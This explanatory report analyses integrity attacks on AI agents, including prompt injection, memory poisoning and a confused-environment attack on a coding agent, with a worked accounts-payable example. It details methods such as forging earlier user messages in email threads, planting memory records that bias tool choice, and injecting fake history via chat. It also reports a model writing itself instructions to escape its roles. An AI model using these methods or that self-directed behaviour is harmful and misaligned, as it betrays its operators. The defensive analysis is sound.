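# Attacks on an AI agent's integrity: changed state, invalid commands and injected text

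## The parts of an AI agent and the places an attacker can reach

An AI agent is a language model that acts through ordinary software. A model by itself only turns text into more text, so developers add a program called the *harness*, which builds the model's input, reads its output and carries out the actions specified there, such as searching a mailbox or moving money. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

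Agents are useful largely because they read things that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages and bug reports, and then act with their owner's permissions. This also makes them vulnerable, because a stranger who can influence what an agent stores, reads or runs can sometimes get it to act for him. Such attacks violate the agent's *integrity*, the property that only those entitled to change its state, inputs and actions do so.

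Suppose a company runs an accounts agent that reads suppliers' emails, keeps a table of approved suppliers and their bank accounts, and can call one function that moves money, `pay(supplier_id, amount)`. Code in the harness requires a person's approval for any payment above 5,000 euros. The harness also looks up the supplier's bank account number in the table, so `pay` doesn't take one.

### One pass round the loop

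*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The accounts agent would work in much the same way. A clerk might type, for example, "pay this morning's invoices".

1. The harness assembles the *context*, meaning the text the model receives at this step. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, with descriptions of the tools), the clerk's request, anything the harness retrieves from memory, and the results of earlier tool calls.
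2. The model produces text. This may be a message to the clerk, in which case the loop ends. Otherwise it is a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness run a function with given arguments, for instance `pay(114, 3200)`. No money has moved yet.
3. The harness checks the call and runs it. It parses the text, confirms that `pay` exists and that both arguments are of the right type, and compares 3,200 with 5,000. At 6,000 it would have stopped and asked a person.
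4. The harness adds the result ("payment sent") to the context, behind everything already there, and queries the model again.
5. The harness stores some of what happened, perhaps the conversation history or a note for later sessions. What the agent keeps between steps or sessions is its *state*, and the supplier table is part of it.

Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's request to the final message, and a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

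The context contains much more than the user's message. Codex puts tool definitions, the current working directory, a description of file and network permissions, and instructions collected from several sources before that message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

Text also stays in the context for a long time. Codex appends every call and its output to the existing prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one and the server can reuse earlier computation. As a result, a sentence from the first email is still in the context when the model proposes its fortieth call. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and whether a planted sentence survives depends on what goes into that list.

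The harness does not necessarily check every tool equally, so sandboxing has to be assessed for each tool. Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

### The loop in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's part of the loop as a single expression, which in compact form is:

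`a_t ~ f(p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)`

Here `t` counts steps, and `a_t` is the action at step `t`, either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user. `f` is the language model, and `p` is the request that began the task. `Tr_{t-1}` is the trajectory, an ordered list of all earlier actions, each paired with the observation it returned. `M_t` is memory that persists across tasks and sessions, in which Siu and colleagues include the system prompt, user preferences and summaries of past conversations. `~` means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same three inputs can produce a different action on another run.

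For the accounts agent at its third step, `p` is "pay this morning's invoices". `Tr_2` might hold a mailbox search and the list it returned, then one opened email and its text. `M_3` holds the system prompt and perhaps a note that supplier 114 bills monthly.

The expression has no term for the harness's check. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, put the harness back by giving it two functions, one on each side of the model:

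`c_t = φ(τ_t, ρ)`

`y_t ~ M_θ(c_t)`

`a_t = ψ(y_t, τ_t, ρ)`

The function `φ` builds the context `c_t` from the history so far, `τ_t` (which includes the request), and from `ρ`, the agent's persistent memory and installed add-ons. `M_θ` is the model, not memory, and `y_t` is its raw output. The function `ψ` turns `y_t` into the action `a_t`, and may parse, validate, alter or block the output or ask for confirmation. If the model outputs `pay(114, 6000)` and `ψ` asks for confirmation, `y_t` is that call and `a_t` is the request for a person's approval. So Ruan and colleagues use `a_t` for what the harness produces from the model's output, while Siu and colleagues use it for what comes straight from the model.

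The gap between `y_t` and `a_t` is a *code boundary*, a point where ordinary software allows or blocks what comes through. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises engineers to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and to validate its output there before anything runs.

The supplier table shows that an attack can succeed without reaching the model's side of the loop. In the scheme of Siu and colleagues, the table would belong to the environment, the state of the external systems on which actions operate. Its contents reach the model only if a tool reads them. Someone who replaces the bank account in row 114 therefore redirects the money without touching `p`, `Tr` or `M`. The model receives the same text it would have received without the attack and proposes the right call, but the harness pays the wrong person.

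### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Computer security had names for these harms long before AI agents existed. NIST's glossary entry for *information security* gives three goals. Confidentiality means keeping to authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. The accounts agent breaches confidentiality if it forwards one supplier's bank details to another, and integrity if it pays a forged invoice.

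Availability fails if the agent gets stuck and pays nobody. This can happen without a flood of network traffic. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) covers attackers who use ordinary inputs, such as documents, tickets or URLs, to make an agent repeat its tool calls, retries or calls to sub-agents. Each repetition may also cost money, which adds to the damage.

The three goals overlap more for agents than their definitions suggest. An outsider who wants the bank details will usually have to get the agent to do something that no authorized person requested, which is already a breach of integrity. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list subverting integrity both as a goal in itself and as a means to other goals, such as data theft.

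Integrity also has more than one sense, and the narrower one is too weak here. NIST defines *data integrity* as the property that data has not been altered without authority in storage, in processing or in transit. A fraudulent email can meet that standard, because it arrives exactly as the fraudster wrote it. NIST defines *system integrity* as the quality a system has when it performs its intended function unimpaired, free from unauthorised manipulation. An accounts agent that pays out because of the fraudulent email fails that second test. Siu and colleagues use the wider sense, counting it as a violation of integrity when an agent executes commands for unauthorised sources or pursues objectives outside its remit. One of their examples is redirecting funds to an unauthorised account.

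### The confused deputy

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's call for evidence that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The *confused deputy* illustrates both points. It is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf.

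Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the original story, which he says is nearly true, about a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had a licence to write files in a directory named SYSX, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the company's bills.

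It is hard to say which program was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and according to Hardy it became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, and it had no way to mark which it was using for each file.

The accounts agent is in the compiler's position because it can call `pay` and a supplier cannot. If a supplier's email leads the agent to make a payment that the clerk never intended, the supplier has in effect used the agent's authority. The approval rule does not catch such payments below 5,000 euros, because it checks only the amount and not whose wishes the payment serves.

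Hardy's solution is a design in which a program refers to a file through an object that also carries the permission to write to it, so a file name alone gives no access. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that language models allow a solution of that kind. He calls them "inherently confusable" because nothing inside a model separates instructions from data, and he concludes that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. This is a practitioner's argument about how current models work, not a proof. Even readers who find him too pessimistic can use his rule for estimating the damage, which is to assume that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and ask what the worst outcome would be.

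For the accounts agent, the worst outcome includes any number of payments of up to 5,000 euros each, to any supplier in the table, without human review. Paying anyone else would first require adding them to the table, but the agent maintains that table, so this requirement offers limited protection.

### Four points of entry

An outsider can influence the accounts agent at four points in its loop: its stored state, the interface to its tools, the text it reads during a task, and the user's request.

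Corrupted *stored state* can cause harm weeks after the attack. In the memory attack that Ruan and colleagues study, the task is harmless, as is everything the agent reads from outside while doing it, but a false rule or forged authorisation has been in memory since an earlier session. An investigator who examined only the session in which the money was transferred would find no hostile email. The same is true of the altered bank account in row 114.

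At the *tool interface*, the danger is a command that the harness or the tool handles wrongly. The call may be malformed, the current state may forbid it, or one of its arguments may change what the tool executes. Even if the model misreads nothing and copies a supplier's reference correctly into an argument, the tool may still cause damage when it processes that string. Lists of attack surfaces often omit the tool interface. *VeriGrey* (2026) lists the user's prompt, the environment that an agent reads through its tools, persistent memory and third-party components. The four scenarios of Ruan and colleagues are similar. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do include tools, and cite a study that found 19 flaws permitting remote code execution across 11 agent frameworks, which seems reason enough to include the interface.

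*Text read during a task* enters through the observations in `Tr`. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request but can send an email or post a comment that the agent will later retrieve. They point out that a single tool result mixes data the attacker controls with data the attacker does not. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender field, while the attacker writes the subject and body. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text.

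The last part is *the user's own request*, `p`. The person typing may have stolen the clerk's login, or may be the clerk, asking the agent to pay a 9,000-euro invoice in two halves so that no one has to approve it. Whether the second case is an attack depends on what the clerk has authority to decide.

One attack can pass through several of these points. For example, an attacker emails a false notice of new bank details, the agent copies them into the table, and a month later a valid call to `pay` sends money to the wrong account. The point of entry is the email, even though the false details are stored in the table and nobody notices the problem until the payment.

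Third-party add-ons are harder to place in this scheme. A *skill* is a package that extends what an agent can do, and an attacker may supply one that contains hidden instructions. *VeriGrey* treats this as a supply-chain attack, separate from the others. Ruan and colleagues group installed skills with memory, because both persist outside the harness and the agent reads both as it works. This report follows their grouping and counts a poisoned skill as corrupted stored state.

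This account does not cover changes to the model's weights or the harness's own code. Someone who can delete the approval check from the code does not need to deceive the agent, and no check inside the agent would stop him. Siu and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues also exclude such changes. This leaves out real threats. NIST's call for evidence also covers poisoned training data and deliberate backdoors, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun include malicious insiders.

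Changing the figure of 5,000 euros is out of scope if it is written into the harness's code. But if the harness reads the figure from a settings file that the agent can write to, the figure is part of the agent's state, and an outsider may be able to reach it.

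## How to decide whether an input is an attack

Wording alone cannot show whether an input is an attack. An accounts agent could receive the same sentence, "please note our new bank details", from a real supplier or from a fraudster. Researchers have gradually added other criteria to the definition of an attack, such as who wrote the text and what the writer had the right to decide.

### Starting from the text

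*Prompt injection* is the usual name for attacks through text that a model reads. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024) gives an influential definition, in which an injection modifies the data an application works on so that the application does a task the attacker chose instead of the user's task. In the paper's example, a hiring manager has a model check résumés for three years' experience with a programming library, and an applicant adds a line to his résumé ordering the model to answer yes.

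Siu and colleagues report that several agent benchmarks adopted this definition, which they shorten to say that an attack occurs when a data input contains a prompt. That is far too broad. A recipe from a website the user doesn't control contains a prompt if it says "bake at 350°F", but a user who asks an agent to follow the recipe wants it to obey that line. Invoices also contain prompts, such as "pay within 30 days".

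A defence built on the short form must either block such lines or let in everything that resembles them. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. An injection detector there cut the attackers' success by 86%, but the agent went from completing 69.0% of its tasks when nobody attacked it to completing 41.5%. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026), a survey, reports that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress contextual inputs, and then fail in realistic settings where the agent needs that context.

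The recipe objection is a little unfair to Liu and colleagues. Under their actual wording, the recipe is not an attack, because nobody tampered with it and baking is the user's own task. Even the formula Siu and colleagues use to restate the older definition requires an action that does not serve the user's objective.

The definition has other gaps. The words "instead of" exclude an attack that completes the user's task and adds something, as when the agent pays the invoices and also mails the supplier table to a stranger. The definition also doesn't account for permission. A manager who adds "pay the deposit too" to a shared document has modified the data and changed the task, but he may have every right to do so. Lecture slides from UT Austin partly address this with a definition adapted from NIST and OpenAI, in which a third party places the text and the model departs from the task that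 a user with higher trust intended.

### The execution context

Siu and colleagues call an action secure or insecure only relative to an *execution context*, which holds everything that bears on whether someone authorised it:

`C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)`

In the agent loop, the model receives the request `p`, the trajectory `Tr_{t-1}` and the memory `M_t` as its inputs. `E_t` is the state of external systems, including the supplier table. `S_auth,t` is the set of authenticated sources at step `t`, such as a clerk who has logged in. It excludes web pages, outside files and logged-out users. The permission graph `G = (S, R)` consists of the set `S` of all sources and the set `R` of permitted pairs. If (clerk, supplier table) is in `R`, the clerk may access or influence the table.

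To judge an action against this context, a checker would need information that no log contains. Siu and colleagues define five *oracle functions* to supply it. These are idealised components that always return the right answer, and real checkers can only approximate them.

- `H_p(p)` returns `o_0`, the objective behind the request.
- `H_Tr(Tr_{t-1}, o_0)` returns 1 if the steps so far serve that objective, and 0 otherwise.
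- `H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0)` returns 1 if the action now proposed serves it, and 0 otherwise.
- `I(a_t, f, M_t, p, Tr_{t-1})` returns the inputs that functioned as instructions for the action.
- `L(x)` returns the source or sources of an input `x`.

A secure action has four properties. The first, *task alignment*, requires that `o_0` belong to `O`, the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and that `H_Tr` equal 1. A cooking assistant violates it if its user asks for ingredients and it starts shopping for a skillet. The second, *action alignment*, requires that `H_a` equal 1. The accounts agent would violate it by opening personnel files while paying invoices, even if the rest of the run stayed on task.

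*Source authorization* requires that every instruction behind the action come from a source in `S_auth,t`. *Data isolation* requires that `R` permit the data in a tool call to flow from each of its sources to each of its destinations. An agent that puts one supplier's bank details into a message to another supplier violates data isolation, regardless of who told it to.

Siu and colleagues use an example to show why source authorization has to be a separate property. A user asks the cooking assistant to order tonight's ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular stored payment card. The assistant is still ordering dinner, and paying by card serves that purpose, so the instruction passes both alignment tests. It fails source authorization because only the user should choose the card.

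Their combined formula doesn't deliver this result. In it, the source condition holds for an instruction from source `s` if

`s ∈ S_auth,t  or  H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1`

The second half of the source condition is meant to let the agent follow recipes. However, the formula already requires `H_a = 1` separately. Any action that meets this requirement also meets the source condition, so the source condition never rules out an action by itself, and the card purchase counts as secure. The framework needs a way to express that a recipe site may set the oven temperature but not choose the card.

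Also, nobody has built these oracles. Siu and colleagues describe `I` as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and they admit that influence comes in degrees while `I` returns only yes or no. Their skillet example shows the difficulty. They class the purchase as the agent's own drift because no outside source commanded it, but the agent went looking for a pan because the recipe recommended a brand.

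### Injection and memory poisoning redefined

Under the framework, *indirect prompt injection* occurs when both some source behind the agent's instructions is unauthenticated (outside `S_auth,t`) and the agent's action does not serve its task (`H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 0`). For example, an agent summarising customers' emails might follow an instruction in one of them to send all customer data to an outside address. The instruction came from an unauthenticated source, and the action has nothing to do with summarising. An instruction such as "Bake at 350°F" meets only the first condition, so it is not an injection under this definition.

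*Direct prompt injection* comes from an authenticated user. For example, a customer tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm, which the operator has told it never to reveal. Source authorization holds because the customer is authenticated, but task alignment, measured here against the operator's objective, fails: `H_Tr(Tr_{t-1}, o_system) = 0`. The same request from an internal auditor might be legitimate.

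*Jailbreaking* looks similar, but Siu and colleagues use the set `O` to distinguish it. In a jailbreak, the attacker pursues an objective that the agent should refuse in every context, such as instructions for a biological weapon, so `o_0` is outside `O`. The distinction matters in practice because a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may still give away the pricing algorithm. Not everyone uses the terms this way. In January 2024 the programmer Simon Willison complained on his blog that NIST's taxonomy of attacks had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

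*Memory poisoning* happens in two steps. At `t_1`, an unauthenticated source gets a false statement into the agent's memory, for instance that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases. At `t_2`, Alice asks for data, and the agent retrieves the statement and acts as if `R` contained the pair (Alice, database), although it does not. Alice may be honest and properly logged in, and her request may contain nothing suspicious, so a check at `t_2` has to consult the permissions themselves rather than the agent's memory of them.

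### Authority over one decision

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what the card example lacked. It classes any attempt to influence a decision as an injection if the attempt exceeds the source's authority over that particular decision. A false statement about a rule, a fact or a consequence can therefore be an injection, just as a command can. In the paper's tests, false claims about rules, available actions or current facts succeeded more often on average than text that simply named the outcome the attacker wanted.

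Their benchmark covers *task tampering*, in which the attacker spoils a task already in progress, for example by changing an amount. A case belongs in it if it meets three conditions:

1. The attacker controls content that the agent meets while doing the user's task, and has written it from what someone in his role would know or from plain invention.
2. The user's request fixes the decision, or names a record or procedure visible to the agent that resolves it, and the attacker wants a different result.
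3. Accepting the planted content would produce a harmful outcome that the researchers have defined beforehand.

In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a claim that the refund is $1,074.99. This claim is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user instead asks only what reason the buyer gave, and the buyer lies about the damage, Zhang and colleagues call the lie misinformation because the buyer is the right source for that answer. An agent would ordinarily need independent evidence to detect the lie.

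The second condition was the hardest to apply. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed 92.8% of the time on the first condition, 84.7% on the second and 98.2% on the third. The final set has 90 cases. The cases were designed to make explicit which record has the authority to resolve what. This is seldom explicit in ordinary requests, so agreement would probably be lower on real mailboxes.

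### When the agent cannot know

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object that even with the right definition of an attack, an agent may lack the facts it needs to apply it. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that, if true, would make the requested action appropriate.

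Their formal argument compares two states of the world. In `w+` the action is appropriate, say because supplier 114 really has changed banks. In `w-` an attacker has sent the same message. The agent's observation `o` includes everything it has verified and everything it has not, and it is the same in both states. If the agent performs action `a` with probability `π(o, a)`, then

`π(o, a) + [1 − π(o, a)] = 1`

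where the first term is the chance of carrying out the attack in `w-` and the second is the chance of blocking the honest request in `w+`. An agent that updates the bank account 30% of the time helps the fraudster in 30% of the bad cases and turns away the supplier in 70% of the good ones. No training changes the sum. Nor would replacing the agent with a human clerk who had only the same email to go on.

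The theorem is narrower than the paper's title because it applies only where such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that one exists in every deployment. They also acknowledge that more verification can tell the two states apart. A cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user or a check of outside records might be enough. But they argue that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts while each kind of verification covers only some of them, so a fully autonomous agent will keep meeting pairs it can't separate. This argument is informal, and the word "always" depends on it.

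Their experiments show that an email's wording helps little in deciding whether it is an attack. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version the sender claimed that someone had already authorised the user's email assistant to act, and in the other the sender said only, for example, that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, scored 0.43 and 0.59 (AUROC) at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers deliberately kept familiar attack phrases out of all the emails, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers detect cruder attacks.

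In a second test, a model repeatedly rewrote emails to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message that its user had not authorised. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that were not rewritten. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. But the assistant's instructions told it to send messages without asking the user first, which ruled out one of the paper's recommended remedies.

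Zhang and colleagues cite this paper and respond by making the problem easier. In every case in their benchmark, the user's request states the boundary. The benchmark therefore excludes cases without a stated boundary, though these may still be prompt injection. An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggests that real users would also benefit from stating the boundary. They gave agents email threads that mixed an authorised internal job with an unauthorised message to an outsider. Without an explicit rule, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user said that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent it in 12%, and the other two never did.

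The objection is therefore strongest for a general assistant whose user says "handle my email". The accounts agent makes few kinds of decision, and the company can write down who decides each one. For a change of bank account, the company can also call the supplier on a number it already had. The call distinguishes `w+` from `w-` unless the attacker also controls that phone.

### Source trust, delegated authority and lasting change

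*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts indirect injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. It classifies the injected text together with the user's task and the system that receives the text.

| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy marks the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One payload holds the whole attack, or several each hold a part |
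| Presentation visibility | The user's view shows the injection, or hides it |
| Instruction interpretability | A reviewer can read it directly, or must translate or decode it |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if a stated condition is met |
| Agent state modification | It seeks no lasting change to the agent, or it does |
| Topic relation | It is unrelated to the subject of the user's task, or related |
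| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their arguments and outputs |
| Original-task completion | The attacker wants the user's task to fail, or to succeed alongside the attack |

Chang and colleagues label agent state modification, intended effect and original-task completion according to what the attacker designed the injection to do, regardless of how the agent responds. An injected order is still an attack if the agent ignores it.

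A trusted source can still contain an attack. Chang and colleagues describe a legitimate skill package into which an attacker had inserted invisible instructions. The package counted as a trusted source because the user had accepted it. They conclude that trust in a source does not authorise every instruction inside it, because the user's task and the governing policy limit any delegated authority. For example, a document might contain the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to report if the user asked for a summary.

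It is safer to call a source untrusted only with respect to a particular decision. For example, a supplier is a good source for its own invoice number but not for the company's approval limit.

Lasting changes to an agent's state need separate attention because they can erase the evidence of where a statement came from. Chang and colleagues compare an invoice containing an instruction to forward a copy of itself with one containing an instruction to save a rule about forwarding every invoice. If the agent stores the rule, deleting the invoice doesn't remove it. The rule may later enter the context as trusted guidance, and a defence that restricts only untrusted text may then let it through.

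### Questions to ask, in order

These definitions can be combined into a procedure that applies to one decision at a time, since a single email may contain both an acceptable request and an unacceptable one.

1. *Which decision would change if the agent accepted the input?* It might be the amount of a payment, a row in the table, or the need for approval.
2. *Who supplied the part of the input that bears on that decision?* A name in the text is not enough, and neither is a quoted message. The answer should come from records the sender cannot write. If no one outside the agent supplied anything relevant, the problem is an error by the agent.
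3. *Who has authority over that decision?* The operator's rules come first, and the user's request delegates authority within them. If the source has authority, the input is not an injection, although it may still be false.
4. *If the source lacks authority, does the input conflict with what the rightful source has decided or delegated?* A recipe's oven temperature doesn't. Where there is a conflict, the agent should treat the input as an attack, even if the sender may have made an honest mistake.
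5. *Can anyone establish these answers before the agent acts?* If not, the action should wait for a check through a channel the sender does not control.
6. *Would the agent keep the result?* If so, the check must come before the agent writes anything to its state, and the harness should record the source with the value.

Timing matters in the fifth question. Siu and colleagues warn that a property may be true when the agent checks it but false by the time the agent acts, for example if someone replaces a file in between. If the agent checks a bank account at nine o'clock and the harness sends a payment at noon, the payment needs to go to that same account.

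### The accounts agent's cases

*An administrator edits the supplier table.* The edit determines where supplier 114's money goes, and the company has authorised the administrator to record that decision. The edit is not an attack, and if it contains a typing error, it is a mistake. If a thief has stolen the administrator's login, the answer to the second question changes and the edit is *direct state modification*, a change to what the agent has stored. The case is harder if the administrator enters his own account number. He has proved his identity and has permission to edit the table, so he passes a check on either, but nobody authorised him to choose that payee.

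If a supplier truthfully emails a company about its new bank account, the email is legitimate, because the supplier may decide where it receives its money. The company still decides when its own records change. If company policy requires a phone call first and the agent updates the records without one, the agent has broken a rule, but it hasn't been attacked.

*A stranger sends the same report falsely.* This is an attack, because the stranger has no authority over supplier 114's account and his email conflicts with what the supplier wants. The email doesn't have to contain an order. If the agent goes wrong by believing a false statement of fact, the attack is *data injection*. In *instruction injection*, the model obeys planted text as though someone with authority had written it. Judged by the email alone, this case and the honest one may be the same pair of states as `w+` and `w-`. The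 fifth question separates them. Under the sixth, the agent must make the phone call before the update, since the table persists after the task.

An invoice contains an instruction, such as "Pay 3,200 euros within 30 days." When the clerk has asked the agent to pay the morning's invoices, the agent opens the invoice to find that instruction, so it is not an attack. A line that tells the agent to treat the supplier as exempt from approval is an attack, because suppliers have no say in the approval rule. An inflated amount is harder to classify. If the clerk told the agent to check amounts against purchase orders, the purchase order determines the correct amount, and the inflated figure is an injection by the test of Zhang and colleagues. If the company accepts whatever suppliers bill, the invoice is the designated source for the amount, and the supplier has committed ordinary fraud, which software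 against injections is unlikely to find.

*A user tries to override the operator.* A clerk writes that the approval rule doesn't apply today and asks for a payment of 9,000 euros. The clerk can decide which invoices to pay but can't change the limit, so this is direct injection. The payment won't go through, because the harness compares the amount with the 5,000-euro limit whether or not the message influences the model. Two payments of 4,500 euros would pass. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their properties don't fully capture violations made up of steps that are each acceptable alone. Whether the clerk has broken a rule depends on whether the operator meant the limit to cover each payment or each invoice, which can't be determined from the clerk's message.

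*The agent makes a mistake on its own.* It might pay the same invoice twice, though no input suggested doing so. The company loses as much as it would to a fraudster, but asking the second question reveals no outsider. The remedy is a more reliable agent or a check for duplicates in the harness.

A stranger example comes from an OpenAI report that Willison discussed in a September 2026 note. During training, a model that was adding a feature to a web service summarised its work to save space. It then added instructions to the summary saying that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour, and a later summary omitted the text. Willison classes this under "self-generated prompt injections". In the terms of Siu and colleagues, the agent itself is the source of the instructions and has no authority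 to set its own objectives. This is a serious fault, but it differs in kind from an outsider's attack, and filtering outsiders' text would not prevent it.

### A confused environment

Some attacks come from outside but involve no planted instruction. Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether the agent's commands may run. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that loaded a standard Python module. That module loaded a file from the archive that had the same name as another standard module, and this ran the attacker's code. Rehberger claims that the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

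Willison first described this as prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. He renamed it a "confused environment" attack, because the harm came from the environment in which the agent ran an otherwise ordinary command.

The framework of Siu and colleagues does not suit this case well. Under `I`, there would be no hostile input that functioned as an instruction, and running the code may well have served the user's task, so `H_a` could equal 1. The conditions of Zhang and colleagues fit only loosely, since the model did not have to accept any claim. The ordered questions work better because they start with the decision, which here was which code would run under the name of a standard module. The archive's author supplied that code, had no authority over the choice, and caused a result that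 the user did not want.

Something similar could happen in the accounts office if the harness unpacked suppliers' attachments into the folder from which it loads the supplier table. An attachment with the right file name would replace the table, and the next call to `pay` would send money to the attacker's chosen account. The model might never read any false text, in which case inspecting its context would not reveal the attack. The fault is in where the harness puts files. Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to run coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and to keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

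## Direct changes to an agent's memory, history and settings

Attackers usually change what an agent has stored by writing to the storage themselves or by sending the agent something that it then saves, rather than by overwriting the data with an attachment, as with the supplier table. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the two usual methods direct and indirect memory injection. The direct route requires access to the storage, for example through a misconfigured database, a compromised server or a job at the company. The indirect route may require only an email address. Both can leave the same false entry, but a database password does not stop the indirect route, because the agent has permission to write to the database.

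### What an agent stores

| Stored item | What it controls later | Example of a harmful change to the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory records | Facts and preferences that the harness adds to later contexts | A note that supplier 114 needs no approval |
| Conversation history | What the model takes to have happened already | An invented exchange in which the clerk approved a payment |
| Saved plans and past cases | The steps the agent repeats on similar tasks | A "successful" run that skipped the purchase order |
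| Configuration files | Which actions need approval, and which tools the agent may use | A higher approval limit, if the limit is in a file |
| Tool descriptions | Which tool the model picks, and when | A line in a currency converter's description that calls for an email first |
| Skills | Whole procedures that the agent loads and follows | An invoice-matching skill with one extra step |

A false memory can do harm only if it enters the context and influences the model, whereas a changed approval limit takes effect immediately because the harness applies it without the model. In the table, "history" means the record the harness keeps, so an email that quotes an invented conversation is injected text until the agent saves it.

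Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

1. *An explicit instruction.* The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
2. *A standing policy.* The system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
3. *Compaction.* When the context fills up or a session ends, the model summarises it and the harness keeps the summary. An attacker can repeat a claim across several documents so that it looks important, and can make them long enough to trigger the summary.
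4. *Experience turned into procedure.* After a new kind of task, the agent writes up its steps as a skill. If the agent also refines its skills, each run that ends without an error counts as confirmation, including of any step the attacker planted.

The second way is the most difficult for the accounts agent, because a sensible policy would tell it to save information such as a supplier's change of bank.

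### Attackers who can write to the store

Patlan and colleagues tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. For the direct attack, they assumed that the attacker could edit the agent's database. They inserted an entry, written as if a user had sent it, that redirected all future transfers. In a session with no hostile input, a user then requested a transfer to a named recipient on a test network, and the agent sent the tokens to the attacker instead.

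An attacker with this much access to the accounts agent would probably change the account number in row 114 rather than the agent's memory. Memory is a better target when there is no such table, or when the attacker wants to bias the agent's judgement without leaving an obvious alteration.

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does the latter. Its attack changes which tool an agent chooses, for instance making it shut down a server when it should first have read the logs. The attack plants three records: a statistic, an incident report and a policy recommendation. None has to order the agent to do anything, but together they make the risky tool look like the sensible choice. In a memory that already held 300 legitimate records, the attack's best success rate was 85.9%. For the accounts agent, the equivalent might be three notes about late fees that the company incurred while waiting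 to telephone suppliers.

MemMorph's attacker either writes to the memory directly or talks to the agent as an ordinary user. In both cases, he knows enough about the target to run a copy of the software that rewrites records before storage, and to test his records on a local agent with the same tools and system prompt template. That level of knowledge is realistic for an open-source agent with default settings, but less so for one that a company built privately.

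### Attackers who are ordinary users

ElizaOS also kept a single history for all its users and platforms. Patlan and colleagues exploited this without accessing the database directly. Posing as an ordinary user on the chat service Discord, one of them sent a message that imitated the format of stored history and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer money, it sent the money to the attacker's address.

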